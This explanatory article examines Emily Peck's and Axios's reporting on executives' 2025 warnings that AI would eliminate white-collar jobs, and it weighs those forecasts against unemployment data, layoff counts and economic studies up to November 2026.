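# Emily Peck's coverage of executives' warnings that AI will erase white-collar jobs

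## What Amodei and Farley predicted in 2025

Emily Peck is a journalist at the American news site Axios, where she covers the economy and how public policy changes the way Americans live and work. Axios called her a national correspondent in March 2026. By June, Axios (2026) said she wrote the Axios Markets newsletter and had worked at HuffPost and the Wall Street Journal.

In 2025 the heads of several large American companies began to say publicly that artificial intelligence would eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs, meaning office and professional work in fields such as finance, law, consulting, software and administration. This is usually called displacement, which means that a machine does the work and someone loses a job or never gets an offer that an employer would otherwise have made. Two forecasts drew particular attention, one in May from Dario Amodei, chief executive of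 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one in June from Jim Farley, chief executive of Ford. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, and Mike Allen interviewed Amodei for a story that Axios published on May 28; Peck did not conduct the interview.

### Amodei's forecast

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports the forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. Entry-level jobs require little or no experience in the field. The unemployment rate, the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, was 4.2% that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), the US government's monthly jobs report.

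That sentence is a paraphrase by VandeHei and Allen. In the words they quote directly, Amodei mentions only the upper figure, as part of a scenario with a cure for cancer, 10% annual growth, a balanced budget and 20% of people out of work. They do not quote him saying "bloodbath", the word in the headline, and the line that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs in a very short time is their own. Later reports blurred the numbers further. TechSpot wrote that Amodei predicted unemployment would rise "by" 10–20 percent, which does not match what Axios reported on either possible reading. Taken literally, it would mean a rise from 4.2% to about 5%, while a rise of 10–20 percentage points would bring the rate to 14–24%.

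Anthropic's research showed that people were using AI mainly for augmentation, meaning help with a job that a person still does. Amodei expected companies to move toward automation, where the AI does the job itself, perhaps within a couple of years. As VandeHei and Allen describe the process, employers would stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and then replace workers with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. This order would explain why the forecast focuses on beginners, who depend most on new openings. VandeHei and Allen also cited Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn, who had warned that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder for junior software developers, paralegals and first-year law associates.

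Amodei said he was speaking out because AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" and because most of the workers at risk didn't know it. He wanted to jolt the government and rival AI companies into preparing. He conceded that it was strange to warn people about a product he sells, and he had spent that same day on stage promoting it. Critics told him he was hyping it. They have a point, because anyone who says AI can do half of junior office work is also saying what it is worth to an employer. But he also proposed a "token tax" that Anthropic itself would have to pay, which would send perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from model use to the government for redistribution.

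Amodei repeated the forecast that September at an Axios event in Washington, as VandeHei recounted in Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025). His framing shifted considerably over the following year, according to Fortune (2026). His window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the forecast has not yet come true.

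### Farley's remark at Aspen

Farley spoke with the author Walter Isaacson at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 27, 2025. He talked about blue-collar work, or what he calls the "essential economy" of everything that people move, build or fix. Mathews (2025) covered the talk for Fortune the same day in *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind* and did not mention a white-collar forecast. The people left behind in her account are factory employees, construction workers and heating and cooling installers.

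Farley made the forecast in passing, during an argument about schooling. Ma (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar*, quotes him complaining that American education concentrates on four-year degrees and saying that tech companies' hiring of entry-level workers had fallen 50% since 2019. He asked whether that was really where parents wanted all their children to go, then said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." The Autopian's *Ford CEO Says Blue-Collar Workers 'Safe'* quotes him at greater length, including the jobs he thought AI would not replace, such as putting up a power line, building a factory or laying a water system.

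The line became news in early July, when it appeared near the top of *CEOs Start Saying Quiet Part Out Loud* (Cutter and Zimmerman, 2025). The Wall Street Journal story, which the Indian paper Mint reprinted, was about executives who had begun to predict deep job cuts.

Farley was more careful about his own factories. He told Isaacson that robots could take over maybe 10% of Ford's operations so far, and maybe 20% with humanoid robots, but not 80%. He offered no comparable breakdown for office work. The closest thing to evidence in the quoted passage is the drop in tech hiring, which began in 2019, before the current AI tools existed. Like Amodei, Farley had a commercial interest in the subject. The Autopian pointed out that people in the trades tend to drive Ford trucks. Axios' *Why Ford's CEO is screaming about an ignored chunk of the AI* (2025) also quotes him as saying in September that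 he needed 6,000 technicians in his dealerships "on Monday morning".

Farley probably didn't give a deadline. The passages quoted by Ma, by Cutter and Zimmerman, and by The Autopian contain no date. TechSpot wrote that he "did not elaborate", and added "in the coming years" in its own words. The phrase "within the next decade" appears almost three months after the talk in another Fortune article, *Ford's CEO* (Lichtenberg, 2025), as a paraphrase with no supporting quotation. *Ford's CEO* ends with a note disclosing that Fortune used generative AI to help with the first draft. The same passage has Farley warning about junior programmers, clerical staff and historic unemployment, which sounds much more like Amodei. Lichtenberg repeated the ten-year figure in Fortune in April 2026, this time saying that Farley gave it at Aspen. Unless a recording shows otherwise, the figure came from Fortune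 rather than Farley.

### How far the two forecasts agree

| | Amodei, May 2025 | Farley, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Entry-level white-collar | All white-collar, US |
| Share of jobs | Half | "Literally half" |
| Certainty | "Could" happen | "Is going to" happen |
| Deadline | One to five years | None |
| Unemployment | 10–20% | No figure |
| Grounds for the forecast | AI moves from helping workers to doing the job | Fall in entry-level tech hiring |
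| Reason for raising it | To make workers and government prepare | To draw attention to the skilled trades |

Farley's prediction covered far more people than Amodei's, although VandeHei wrote in September that Farley had said "almost the same thing." Farley was talking about half of all white-collar workers, and Amodei about half of those in entry-level jobs. In May 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 70.9 million people in management, professional and related occupations and 30.3 million in sales and office occupations, about 101 million in all. That total overstates white-collar employment because it includes shop assistants, and without the sales jobs it falls to 87 million. Half of all white-collar workers is therefore between 44 and 51 million people, more than a quarter of everyone with a job in the United States. Farley also gave less support for his claim and no date by which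 anyone could check it.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was more guarded. In a June 2025 memo to staff, which Amazon published in full, he wrote that the company would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "in the next few years" as AI made the company more efficient. He did not say by how much. Because Jassy controls that workforce, the memo is partly a statement of intent and is better evidence about Amazon than about the country.

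Arvind Krishna, who runs IBM, disagreed. He told Axios in July that the dire warnings came from a "reality distortion field" among industry leaders and that the outlook for employment was much more promising. In October he still expected a net gain for jobs and productivity at IBM, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), but Fore (2025) reported in *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real* that the company was cutting thousands of jobs within days. Krishna also sells AI to businesses, so selling AI does not by itself predict an executive's view.

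### Do Amodei's two numbers fit together?

Amodei forecast both the share of jobs AI could eliminate and an unemployment rate, but VandeHei and Allen's story doesn't calculate how the two are linked. Labor force figures allow a rough check. In May 2025, the US labor force, everyone working or looking for work, was 170.5 million people, of whom 7.2 million were unemployed. In a labor force of that size, a 10% unemployment rate would mean 17.1 million unemployed, or 9.8 million more, and a 20% rate would mean 34.1 million, or 26.9 million more.

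If all the additional unemployed people came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, there must have been twice as many such jobs to begin with as additional unemployed people, or about 20 million for the lower rate and 54 million for the upper. This assumes that everyone displaced keeps looking for work and nobody finds any, that the labor force stays the same size, and that these losses don't cause others, such as when a restaurant closes because its office-worker customers have no income.

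The lower figure is conceivable, since it requires roughly one white-collar job in five to be entry-level. The upper figure requires more than half of them to be, or about 54 million jobs. The bureau counted only 50.7 million employed people aged 20 to 34 in all occupations, including nurses, cooks and roofers. Some people start in a new field at 40, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

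The bureau publishes no count of entry-level white-collar jobs, as the writer Robin Sloan complained on the day the Axios story ran. In *What do people do all day?*, Sloan (2025) openly guessed that 10% of the 40 million people in professional and related occupations were entry-level, so losing half of those jobs would eliminate about 2 million. This estimate leaves out managers and office support staff. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that rejects the warnings, gives a larger number in *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). It says such jobs make up less than 15% of the labor force, and that losing half of them over five years would eliminate about 2.6 million jobs a year, or 13 million in all. ITIF does not show how it got the 15%, so neither estimate is firm.

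| Starting point | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half of them | Resulting unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan's guess | 4 million | 2 million | 5.4% |
| Needed for Amodei's lower rate | 20 million | 10 million | 10% |
| ITIF's ceiling | 26 million | 13 million | about 12% |
| Needed for Amodei's upper rate | 54 million | 27 million | 20% |

By ITIF's count, the job losses Amodei described could raise unemployment to the bottom of his range but not to the top, 20%. To reach 20%, about 14 million more people would have to lose work elsewhere, through knock-on losses or cuts among experienced staff. Amodei may well have had such losses in mind, since he warned about white-collar professions in general and entry-level jobs especially.

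The assumption that nobody finds other work matters more than the number of jobs lost. If ITIF's 2.6 million losses a year occurred but each displaced person found another job after 22 weeks, about the average time that unemployed Americans had been out of work in May 2025, only about 1.1 million extra people would be unemployed at any moment. The unemployment rate would then be near 4.9%, compared with 12% if none of the 13 million people who lost jobs found another.

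ITIF is optimistic about this, noting that American employers lay off or fire around 20 million people in a normal year, so 2.6 million amounts to about six weeks of ordinary turnover. But people who lose a job in a normal year look for work while other employers are hiring. In the sequence VandeHei and Allen describe, employers first stop hiring, across many fields at once, so a displaced junior analyst can't easily move to another firm. If that happened, unemployment would climb well above 4.9%, even on a modest estimate of the number of entry-level jobs.

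## How Peck reported the warnings and the economists' doubts

Peck's colleagues wrote the Axios stories that paired Amodei's and Farley's forecasts. Axios (2025) led its morning newsletter with one by Erica Pandey on July 9, 2025, VandeHei wrote another that September, and Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column cited both men again in late October. Peck has bylines on two shorter items from early 2026, one about how people use Claude and one about graduates' gloom over the job market.

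She may also have written a story about unemployment among recent graduates, dated May 29, 2025, the day after the Amodei interview. A version ran in the Axios Markets newsletter, which Roush (2026) reports in *Peck returns to Axios Markets newsletter* that Peck co-wrote until Madison Mills took it over sometime in 2025. No byline confirms who wrote the story, so it is safest to credit Axios.

### The story about recent graduates

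Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* covers a report by Matthew Martin, a senior economist at the consulting firm Oxford Economics. Martin used federal data on people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree. On a three-month average, close to 6% of them were unemployed in April 2025, compared with just above 4% of the whole workforce. In the newsletter version, Axios (2025) added that it was new for recent graduates to have the higher rate, since before the pandemic their rate was generally below the national one or about the same.

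Martin told Axios this was "just some of the first evidence" that AI was eliminating entry-level white-collar positions. He thought AI was making experienced staff more productive, so employers needed fewer juniors. That is plausible, but unemployment data can't confirm it. The government's survey records whether people have a job and whether they are looking for one. A graduate whom banks rejected because of AI is counted the same way as one they rejected because of high interest rates.

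Axios was inconsistent about how much Martin had found. In the headline, it stated as fact that AI was keeping graduates out of work. In the first sentence it wrote that AI "may be playing a role", and in the second it called the report "hard evidence". The newsletter version, headed "College grads have a job market problem", was more careful. There Axios attributed the slowdown in tech hiring "in part" to AI, along with higher interest rates and a correction after companies overhired in the pandemic. Neither of those other causes is in the website version.

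Oxford Economics' own summary, *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), came out two days before the Axios story and puts less emphasis on AI. It attributes the graduates' unemployment "primarily" to a structural shift in tech hiring, at a time when the supply of workers was growing strongly. A structural shift is a lasting change in what employers want, not a cyclical one that passes when the economy picks up. The summary then lists a return to normal after the post-pandemic surge and, last, "signs" that AI is displacing entry-level positions at higher rates. AI could be one cause of a structural shift, so this doesn't contradict Martin, but anyone who read only the Axios headline would think Oxford had put AI first.

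On May 30, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) repeated the figures without the caveats, presenting them as an early warning sign of "AI's toll on the white-collar job market". Fortune (2026) reported in January that Oxford now considered the rise in graduate unemployment likely "cyclical rather than structural", nearly the opposite of what the firm had written the previous May. If the later view is right, Axios' hard evidence mostly reflected a slow economy.

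| Version | Explanation of graduate unemployment |
|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, May 27, 2025 | Structural shift in tech hiring and more workers, then post-pandemic correction and signs of AI displacement |
| Axios, headline, May 29 | AI |
| Axios, opening sentence, May 29 | AI "may be playing a role" |
| Axios, newsletter, May 29 | AI "in part", interest rates, pandemic overhiring |
| Axios, May 30 | "AI's toll" |
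| Oxford Economics in Fortune, January 2026 | Probably cyclical |

The figures are also less certain than they appear. Another item in the same newsletter gives the April rate for the same group as 5.27%, and in January Oxford said the rate had peaked at 5.5% in March 2025. A three-month average can't be higher than the highest month in it, so "close to 6%" and the 5.5% peak must come from different series. Axios didn't explain why its own two figures differ. The difference matters because at 5.27%, the gap between recent graduates and all workers is about one percentage point instead of nearly two.

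All workers are also an odd comparison group for people in their twenties, who tend to have higher unemployment than older people with or without AI. Among people of the same age, the unemployment rate for those without a bachelor's degree was 6.91%, still 1.6 points higher than for graduates. Axios contrasted this with gaps of more than 8 points after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2020, but builders and restaurant staff had lost their jobs in huge numbers then. The narrower gap is therefore partly good news for people without degrees.

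The decline in graduates' unemployment advantage may also be partly an illusion. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, traces most of the stories about struggling graduates to Oxford's report and an earlier one from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He points out that between 2006 and 2025 the share of young non-graduates working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for graduates. People who stop looking no longer count as unemployed, so the non-graduates' unemployment rate can fall without any of them finding a job.

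### Peck's items of 2026

Peck's item of January 15, 2026 ran directly below a column in which VandeHei and Allen warned of massive disruption to come, though they conceded that there was little evidence yet of AI destroying large numbers of white-collar jobs. Peck wrote about AI's current effects (Axios, 2026), reporting on a new edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring study of how people use Claude. She concluded that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs by taking over parts of them.

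According to the index, 49% of jobs could now use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36%. Peck described two possible results. In some roles, from data entry to IT, AI takes on much of the work and leaves more of it open to automation, which she called deskilling. In others, it takes over the routine part, so that a radiologist or therapist has more time for clients. Her expert, Anthropic's head of economics Peter McCrory, said Claude could compile a broad overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depended on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

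McCrory works for Amodei, so he is hardly an independent check on the forecast, although Anthropic gains nothing obvious by publishing findings that make its own chief executive look premature. The larger problem is that the index measures how people use Claude, so it doesn't capture a company's decision not to hire a junior analyst. Peck's statement that AI was helping people "instead of putting people out of work" therefore goes further than her source could support. McCrory did maintain his view, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that he was still explaining in July 2026 why the predicted collapse hadn't happened.

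In her other item, in Axios (2026) on March 24, Peck reported a Gallup analysis in which college graduates were much more worried about the job market than workers who hadn't gone to college. That difference could reflect a problem concentrated in office work, but it could also reflect a year of headlines about such a problem.

### The record of past technologies

The most common reply to the warnings in Axios' coverage is an appeal to history. In the graduates story, Axios wrote in its own voice that inventions eliminated telephone operators and typesetters but usually created many more jobs of a different sort, and that car making employed far more people than the horse-and-buggy trade. The next day it attributed a similar point to "many economists", without naming any, who recalled that forecasters had also expected the personal computer and the internet to devastate employment.

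Axios' *AI is creating more work, countering the doomers for now* (December 2025), which shows no byline, ends by quoting the economist Jed Kolko: "Automation has been going on for centuries and jobs still exist." Kolko wrote that in 2018, before ChatGPT, and Axios added only that it was "probably still true".

The argument doesn't fully answer Amodei, because he gave a window of one to five years and the historical record covers decades. Unemployment could reach 10% in 2029 and the country could still have more jobs than ever in 2045. On this reading, VandeHei and Allen barely disagree with the historians, because they accept the long-run point in both their October and January columns and say that the transition is often painful.

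Amodei also disagrees with the long-run point. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones, as they did in the past. According to Carnegie, the alarmed camp generally reasons that AI will substitute for human intellect in many fields at once. A typesetter could retrain for office work that no machine could do, but if AI can also do the job that a displaced paralegal would retrain for, new jobs may not make up for the lost ones this time.

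The one economist in Pandey's July story, which also carried executives' forecasts, leaned the same way and was more alarmed than doubtful. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia called the internet "a minor breeze" compared with what was coming, and said that if AI developed as fast as the heads of the AI companies predicted, "we are utterly unprepared." He did not predict whether it would. The skeptic in the story was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who objected that language models had less common sense than a house cat.

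The failed predictions about computers and the internet are a good reason to ask Amodei for more than a bet, but a weaker reason to be confident about the next five years, because no earlier machine did general office work.

### Other reasons for weak hiring

Axios first mentioned interest rates and pandemic overhiring in the May newsletter. In October, its *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) blamed sluggish demand, inflation and corporate restructuring more than automation. Axios added federal job cuts and restrictive immigration policy in its December story. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, told Axios for that story that a lot was changing in the labor market at once, which Axios said made AI's part hard to isolate.

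These causes are real, but they don't all explain the same thing. Lower immigration would slow job growth, but it ought to make it slightly easier for an American graduate to find a job. Higher interest rates and overhiring better explain graduates' difficulty finding work, because they hit technology companies hardest and the slump in tech hiring began before the current AI tools existed.

They can't rule AI out. When employers stop hiring for any reason, newcomers suffer most, so high interest rates and AI adoption would both leave graduates without offers first. One way to separate the two causes is to compare beginners in occupations where AI can do much of the work with beginners in occupations where it can't. Another is to wait, because a cyclical problem should fade as the economy improves.

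Economists have become less sure of the cyclical explanation. The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (April 2026) reports that they used to attribute rising unemployment among young graduates to interest rates and general uncertainty, and often treated talk of mass job losses as a failure to learn from history. Oxford moved the other way, from a structural explanation to a cyclical one, which suggests that the data did little to constrain anyone's conclusions.

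### Doing tasks and replacing workers

Peck's January item relies on a distinction between tasks and jobs: AI can take over some of a person's tasks without taking over the job. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (April 2026) reported that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reached the same conclusion. They expected AI to change how people work, not to replace them in large numbers.

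After its story on graduates, Axios reported in May 2025 on two companies that had expected AI to replace many of their workers. The payments company Klarna had offered itself in 2023 as OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig" for replacing staff with AI, then hired more support workers because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to replace around 8,000 jobs. Two years later it had replaced only a couple of hundred people, all in human resources, and was hiring more programmers and salespeople. Both cases show executives overestimating the AI of the time, but today's AI is far more capable, so they are a poor guide to what it can't do.

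The distinction also protects workers less than it seems to. Suppose ten people do similar work and AI takes over a quarter of each person's tasks. No job has disappeared, but the remaining work needs only seven and a half people. Unless there is more to do, the employer can manage with eight, most easily by not replacing the next two who leave. This is the mechanism Martin described, and it doesn't require AI that can do a whole job. McCrory's point about expertise implies that beginners would fare worse, because they have the least.

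All ten keep their jobs if demand for their work rises by a third. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, expects a much larger increase. He told an Axios conference in December 2025 that cheaper software would have ten times as many uses, and said his own company was already seeing the effect. He may be right about software, but such growth is harder to imagine in auditing, since a company that needs one audit a year won't order ten because the price has dropped.

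The December story also has some numbers on this, from the fund manager Vanguard. Its analysts compared occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, which is not a count of jobs lost. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, the changes were:

| | Most exposed occupations | All other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | +3.8% | +0.7% |
| Number of jobs | +1.7% | +0.8% |

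Vanguard concluded that AI was making people more productive and freeing them for more valuable work. The wage figures only weakly support that. If a firm employs one senior at $150,000 and two juniors at $60,000 each, the average salary is $90,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't hire another, the average rises to $105,000 without anyone getting a raise. The job figures are better evidence, because they would have shown a general collapse in exposed occupations, and they didn't. But they don't separate beginners, the subject of Amodei's forecast, from other workers. Axios called the findings a snapshot, not a forecast.

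### The charge of vested interest

Critics whom Axios did not name said in May 2025 that AI executives had reason to exaggerate the size and speed of the effect on jobs, because they needed to justify the enormous sums they were raising. LeCun, who had by then left Meta, made a similar argument to Axios a year later. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said, according to Fortune (2026), because they have a "vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He called the warnings "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high school students depressed. VandeHei had told readers the previous September that they should listen to Amodei and other top executives. He and Allen had just spoken privately with 20 such executives, who all said they were reducing their hiring ambitions because of AI.

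Amodei answered the accusation of self-interest in his first interview with Axios, saying skeptics should ask themselves what happens if the AI companies are right. That is a fair argument for preparing, at least where preparation is inexpensive, but it doesn't show that the forecast is likely, since the same reply could defend any sufficiently frightening prediction. His proposal to tax his own industry is a better answer to the accusation, but it isn't evidence for the number he forecast either.

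The charge also has a weakness, because executives who sell AI disagree about jobs, as Krishna's optimism at IBM suggested. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (May 2026) described the heads of the leading AI companies as split over whether their technology would gut white-collar work or supercharge it. Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah had just repeated the company's warnings at a Vatican conference on AI ethics. Optimism about jobs is also good for business, since it reassures customers and governments. Both sides therefore have a commercial motive, which can't be used to tell which one is exaggerating.

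LeCun recommended listening to economists instead, many of whom doubt that AI will eliminate most entry-level office jobs. But Korinek and Martin are economists too. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), finds that AI probably has little effect on total employment but may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. It criticizes AI leaders for amplifying the fears, but misstates Amodei's forecast as half of all white-collar jobs rather than half of entry-level ones.

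## What the labor data showed by November 2026

### The occupational mix

In October 2025, four months after Amodei's interview, Axios reported that the Budget Lab at Yale had found no discernible disruption in the labor market in the 33 months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The lab's researchers looked at how workers were distributed across occupations. If AI were wiping out paralegal work, for example, paralegals would make up a shrinking share of all workers. Fast changes across many occupations would suggest that a technology was reshaping employment. The distribution was changing much as it had when the personal computer arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

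This measure would certainly detect the change Amodei described. By ITIF's count, half of entry-level white-collar jobs is 13 million, or about 8% of everyone employed in May 2025. The measure is much worse at detecting the beginning of such a change. If employers had turned away 200,000 junior analysts and programmers, that would be about 0.1% of all workers. The mix also doesn't account for age, so hiring a 45-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old doesn't change it. The resemblance to the personal computer is only partly reassuring, because computers did change office work a great deal, but over more than 33 months.

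Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also said AI was probably contributing to weak hiring, "but it's not the main thing driving it." He called this "a bit of a guess".

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. In the first nine months of 2025, employers explicitly linked 17,375 cuts to AI. They attributed 208,227 to economic conditions and 293,753 to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government.

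Announced US job cuts attributed to AI rose to 142,393 in January through November 2026, from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Total cuts fell by 41% to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, so AI's share rose from 5% to 21%. The DOGE cuts had inflated the 2025 total, but without them AI's share that year would still have been only 6%.

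The monthly pattern is odd, though. Subtracting each running total from the next gives these figures:

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | 1,900 |
| October–November 2025 | 37,319 | 18,700 |
| December 2025 | 142 | 142 |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 3,700 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 1,265 |
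| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

A few large companies' announcements probably account for most of the swings in job cuts attributed to AI, since AI can't have replaced 37,000 people in two months and then almost nobody in December. In May 2026 AI was the leading reason given for cuts, with 38,579 against 16,587 for economic conditions (CME Group, 2026). In November employers attributed a third of cuts to market and economic conditions and 28% to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

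Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts, but the labor data isn’t buying* (2026) makes the most important point about these numbers, that they record the reasons employers give for cuts rather than the actual causes. Crediting AI makes an executive sound more impressive than admitting that sales are weak. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios in May 2026 that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut. Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI, which is displacement only if a machine took over the work. Meta let nearly 8,000 people go that month after projecting at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year.

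Not all the cuts are final or in offices. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce, largely factory and logistics staff, by 20–30% by 2030. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, describes an "AI boomerang" at other companies, which find that the AI performs worse than they expected and rehire people for the jobs they had eliminated. She says it is hard to know how common this is.

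All of this suggests that the count is too high. But the count also leaves out jobs that employers decided not to fill, which is where Amodei expected the losses to start. In any case, the count is small. The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 are less than 1% of a normal year's layoffs, and they are running at about 6% of the annual losses that ITIF calculated from Amodei's forecast.

### The Stanford payroll study

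The best evidence that AI was already hurting beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study that Stanford economists released in August 2025 and updated that November. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to September 2025, so that ADP gaining or losing customers wouldn't change the results. They also dropped part-time workers and people without a recorded job title. That left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.

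The Stanford economists then sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure to see whether high exposure predicted a fall in employment. Other researchers had estimated exposure by having ChatGPT rate the tasks in each occupation and checking its ratings against people's.

Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers' employment in those occupations rose by 6–9%. Employment fell by nearly 20% among software developers of that age. Young people in less exposed jobs, such as health aides, did as well as older workers or better. Salaries hardly diverged, so employers seem to have adjusted by employing fewer beginners rather than by paying them less.

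The study's best-known figure, a 16% decline, measures young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones. If each group started with 100 young workers, and the exposed group shrank to 94 while the unexposed group grew to 112, the relative decline would be 16%, although the exposed group would have lost only six jobs. The main text gives the estimate as 15 log points, or about 14%, so the decline may be slightly smaller than the headline figure. Neither figure is close to the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

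To get that figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates force a bank to hire fewer tellers and programmers alike, the comparison cancels out that effect, but it can't cancel out something that affects programmers more than tellers at the same bank.

Yale could have missed this because its sample was smaller. The Budget Lab used the Current Population Survey, the government household survey behind the unemployment rate, which reaches 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month. The ADP sample has at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 alone. The two findings are compatible because a modest fall among a small group of workers barely changes the national mix.

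ADP's customers don't perfectly represent the economy, because they tend to grow faster than the typical firm. The economists also caution that factors other than AI may have contributed. Erik Brynjolfsson was somewhat firmer in August 2026, when he told Gaines (2026), "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story." That NPR report, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, still cited the 16% figure.

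### Interest rates and remote work

The main objection concerns timing. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* covers a paper by two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who find that employment in AI-affected work turned down months before ChatGPT came out. They blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. When higher rates slow the economy, fewer workers quit, which leaves even fewer openings for beginners.

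The timing shows that something other than ChatGPT started the slump, but not what kept it going. The Fed stopped raising rates in 2023, yet unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 climbed from 5.5% that spring, a 54-year low, to 8.2% in December 2025. Interest rates can take a long time to affect hiring, but a delay of more than two years seems long. The dates come from economists at Google, which sells AI, though that doesn't make the dates wrong.

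David Deming, an economist at Harvard, puts the start of the decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. He told Gaines that remote work was the more likely cause. Training a beginner takes time and is harder from a distance, and a company that hires remotely can choose experienced people from all over the country.

Two papers that Axios (2026) reported on in June support him. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that unemployment among college graduates under 29 had risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022, mainly in jobs that people can do from home. They attributed roughly 64% of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work. If that share holds for these graduates, remote work accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points, which leaves 0.2 for AI and everything else. In the other paper, economists in Britain used hiring data from the United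 States and three other countries and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

This contradicts the Stanford economists' finding, which they reported held up when they excluded occupations that people can do remotely. The disagreement is hard to settle because jobs that are easy to do remotely also tend to be highly exposed to AI. Programmers, for example, work on computers, so their work is easy to do from home and easy for AI to help with.

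Remote work and interest rates don't easily explain one Stanford result. The economists used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do the work from those where they mostly use it for help. Young people's employment fell in the first group and grew in the second. There is no obvious reason a preference for office-based training would divide occupations that way.

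Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised another objection with Gaines. If AI were replacing beginners, the companies that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. But a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the accounting company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that the firms that invested most in AI had 12% more entry-level employees two years after adopting it. This is good evidence that buying AI doesn't lead directly to cutting junior staff. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because thriving companies can afford more software and more staff, and they may take business from competitors that then shrink.

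Interest rates and remote work probably started the slump and account for much of it. AI probably accounts for some of the rest, especially in software and customer service. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum, the three economists whom Gaines interviewed, remain concerned even if the effect so far is small. All three signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace large numbers of workers.

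### Unemployment and the missing jobs

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% from 4.1% in October, according to the Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Both can happen in the same month because the government counts jobs by asking employers and unemployment by asking households. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades, according to Horsley and Martin's *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (2026), because very few people were losing their jobs.

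In June 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to the New York Fed. Axios had given two figures for April 2025, 5.27% and close to 6%, so the graduates' rate had either risen slightly or hardly changed.

Other figures point to a market where few people lose jobs and few find them. Job openings jumped by 731,000 in April 2026, and professional and business services accounted for 668,000 of them, which Axios took as a sign that AI wasn't reducing demand for office workers. But employers can post openings without filling them, and hiring fell that month to a rate typical of the 2010s, when unemployment was twice as high.

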